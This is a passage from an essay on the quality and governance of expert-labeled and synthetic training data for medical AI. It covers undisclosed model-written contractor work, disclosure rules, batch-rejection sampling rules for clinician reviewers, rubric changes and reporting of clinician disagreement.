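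These conditions affect the data as well as the workers. Suppose a broker hires the triage nurse without telling her whether the chatbot will advise patients at home or help nurses on a ward. A reply that leaves out the ambulance might be acceptable on the ward, where a doctor is close by, but dangerous at home. She can't set the right weight for that criterion without knowing where the chatbot will be used. And if her contract ends after a week, nobody can ask her later why she chose that weight, or whether she still would.

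### Human data that a model may have written

A contractor can also have a model write an answer that a person is supposed to write. None of this reporting measures how often that happens. A reliable figure would be hard to get because contractors who break the rules have good reason to hide it, and a few edits can make a model's text look like a person's. Mercor required Katya to install monitoring software, but that doesn't show how much contractors use AI.

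Even a moderate amount of model-written text in data labeled as human would undermine the usual safeguards. If a hospital believes that 25% of its training data is human, but models wrote 40% of that portion, the real share is 15%. The damage is worse in the small expert sample used to correct a model judge, where verdicts copied from a model distort the correction just as anchoring does.

The hospital could pay for some supervised sessions without access to a model and compare that work with the rest. A large difference would be a reason to investigate, though not proof of cheating, since people may write differently when someone is watching. The hospital could also let contractors use models and ask them to declare it. Honest contractors would then have less to hide, and the hospital could keep the declared items out of any set meant to record independent judgement.

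### What developers have to disclose

Kapania and colleagues surveyed the rules and found that most guidance on synthetic data was about privacy. A November 2024 draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI went a little further, recommending that developers document any methods they used to generate training data and name the models they used. The final code may differ, so developers need to check it before relying on this recommendation.

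The draft recommendation covered training data but not generated tests or scores from model judges, so a developer could follow it without disclosing that one model wrote a test and another scored the answers. Naming the generator also doesn't show whether a qualified person checked its output.

Privacy law may encourage developers to use less real data. One practitioner had to delete customers' feedback after 30 days but could keep a synthetic version. The experts on responsible AI saw a drawback in this. When a hospital uses an invented message instead of a patient's own, there is no author who can object, as the patient could have, even if the generator learned to write it from the messages of patients like her.

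Kapania and colleagues suggest that regulators could require developers to report their prompts, their generation settings and any edits to the output. Companies that sell generators could report how well their models produce data in particular fields. It would also help if developers reported how many items experts examined, how many they rejected, and what the developer then did. Such openness helps outsiders find weaknesses. *MeditronFO*, for example, includes its prompts and describes its filter, so a reader can see that the generator was checking answers against its own labels. Disclosure did not fix this weakness, though, and the researchers left filtering the items that their judges flag to future work.

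### Giving experts lasting influence

None of these accounts describes an expert with a formal right to stop a batch of data. The audit in *MeditronFO* comes closest, because one clinician's rejections led the researchers to change the whole process. But the researchers chose to make that change, and the practitioners who put off their checks under deadline pressure might have chosen differently. Giving experts a right to reject data requires a rule that training can't start without their approval.

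The hospital could set a rule in advance, for example that the nurse checks 60 random messages from each batch and rejects the batch if she finds four or more faults. A batch with faults in 2% of its messages would then fail about 3% of the time, while one with faults in 15% would fail more than 98% of the time. The rule also has to forbid the developer from resubmitting the same batch. A batch with faults in 10% of its messages has a 14% chance of passing on the first try, but about a 52% chance of passing at least once in five tries if the nurse draws a fresh sample each time. Dangerous groups of messages would need their own samples and stricter limits.

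When the nurse rejects a batch, she should record why, because the reason can help improve the next one. The clinicians in *MeditronFO* could fix the instruction about outdated treatments because they explained what was wrong with it. Written reasons also remain after a contractor leaves, which matters because a project can end within days. Kapania and colleagues' interviews describe attempts at documentation that failed for lack of time, so one sentence for each rejected batch and each disputed message is probably more realistic than a long form.

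Experts also need a say when a rubric changes. OpenAI warns that its taxonomies and measurements will change over time, so later results may not be comparable with earlier ones. Even a small edit can change scores. If a developer moves the ambulance from "essential" to "important" in the jaw-pain rubric, its weight falls from 1.0 to 0.7, and the score for a reply that omits only the ambulance rises from 0.74 to 0.81. Before such a change takes effect, the hospital could score a fixed set of replies under both versions and show the nurse those whose scores change most, so that she can decide whether to approve it based on its effects rather than its wording.

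Publishing experts' disagreements would also help. OpenAI reported how often its clinicians agreed, which is better than presenting their view as unanimous, but an overall percentage doesn't show which answers they disputed. *MeditronFO* tested its model judge on 576 comparisons on which every clinician had agreed, and reported a kappa of 0.583 between judge and clinicians. This is a reasonable test of clear cases, but it leaves out the disputed ones, where a developer most needs to know what the judge will do. The clinicians' agreement with one another on safety was low, with a kappa of 0.306.

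Adjudication, as in HealthBench Professional, gives a grader a single standard but can hide how the physicians reached it. Developers should therefore publish the physicians' original votes and reasons along with the result.
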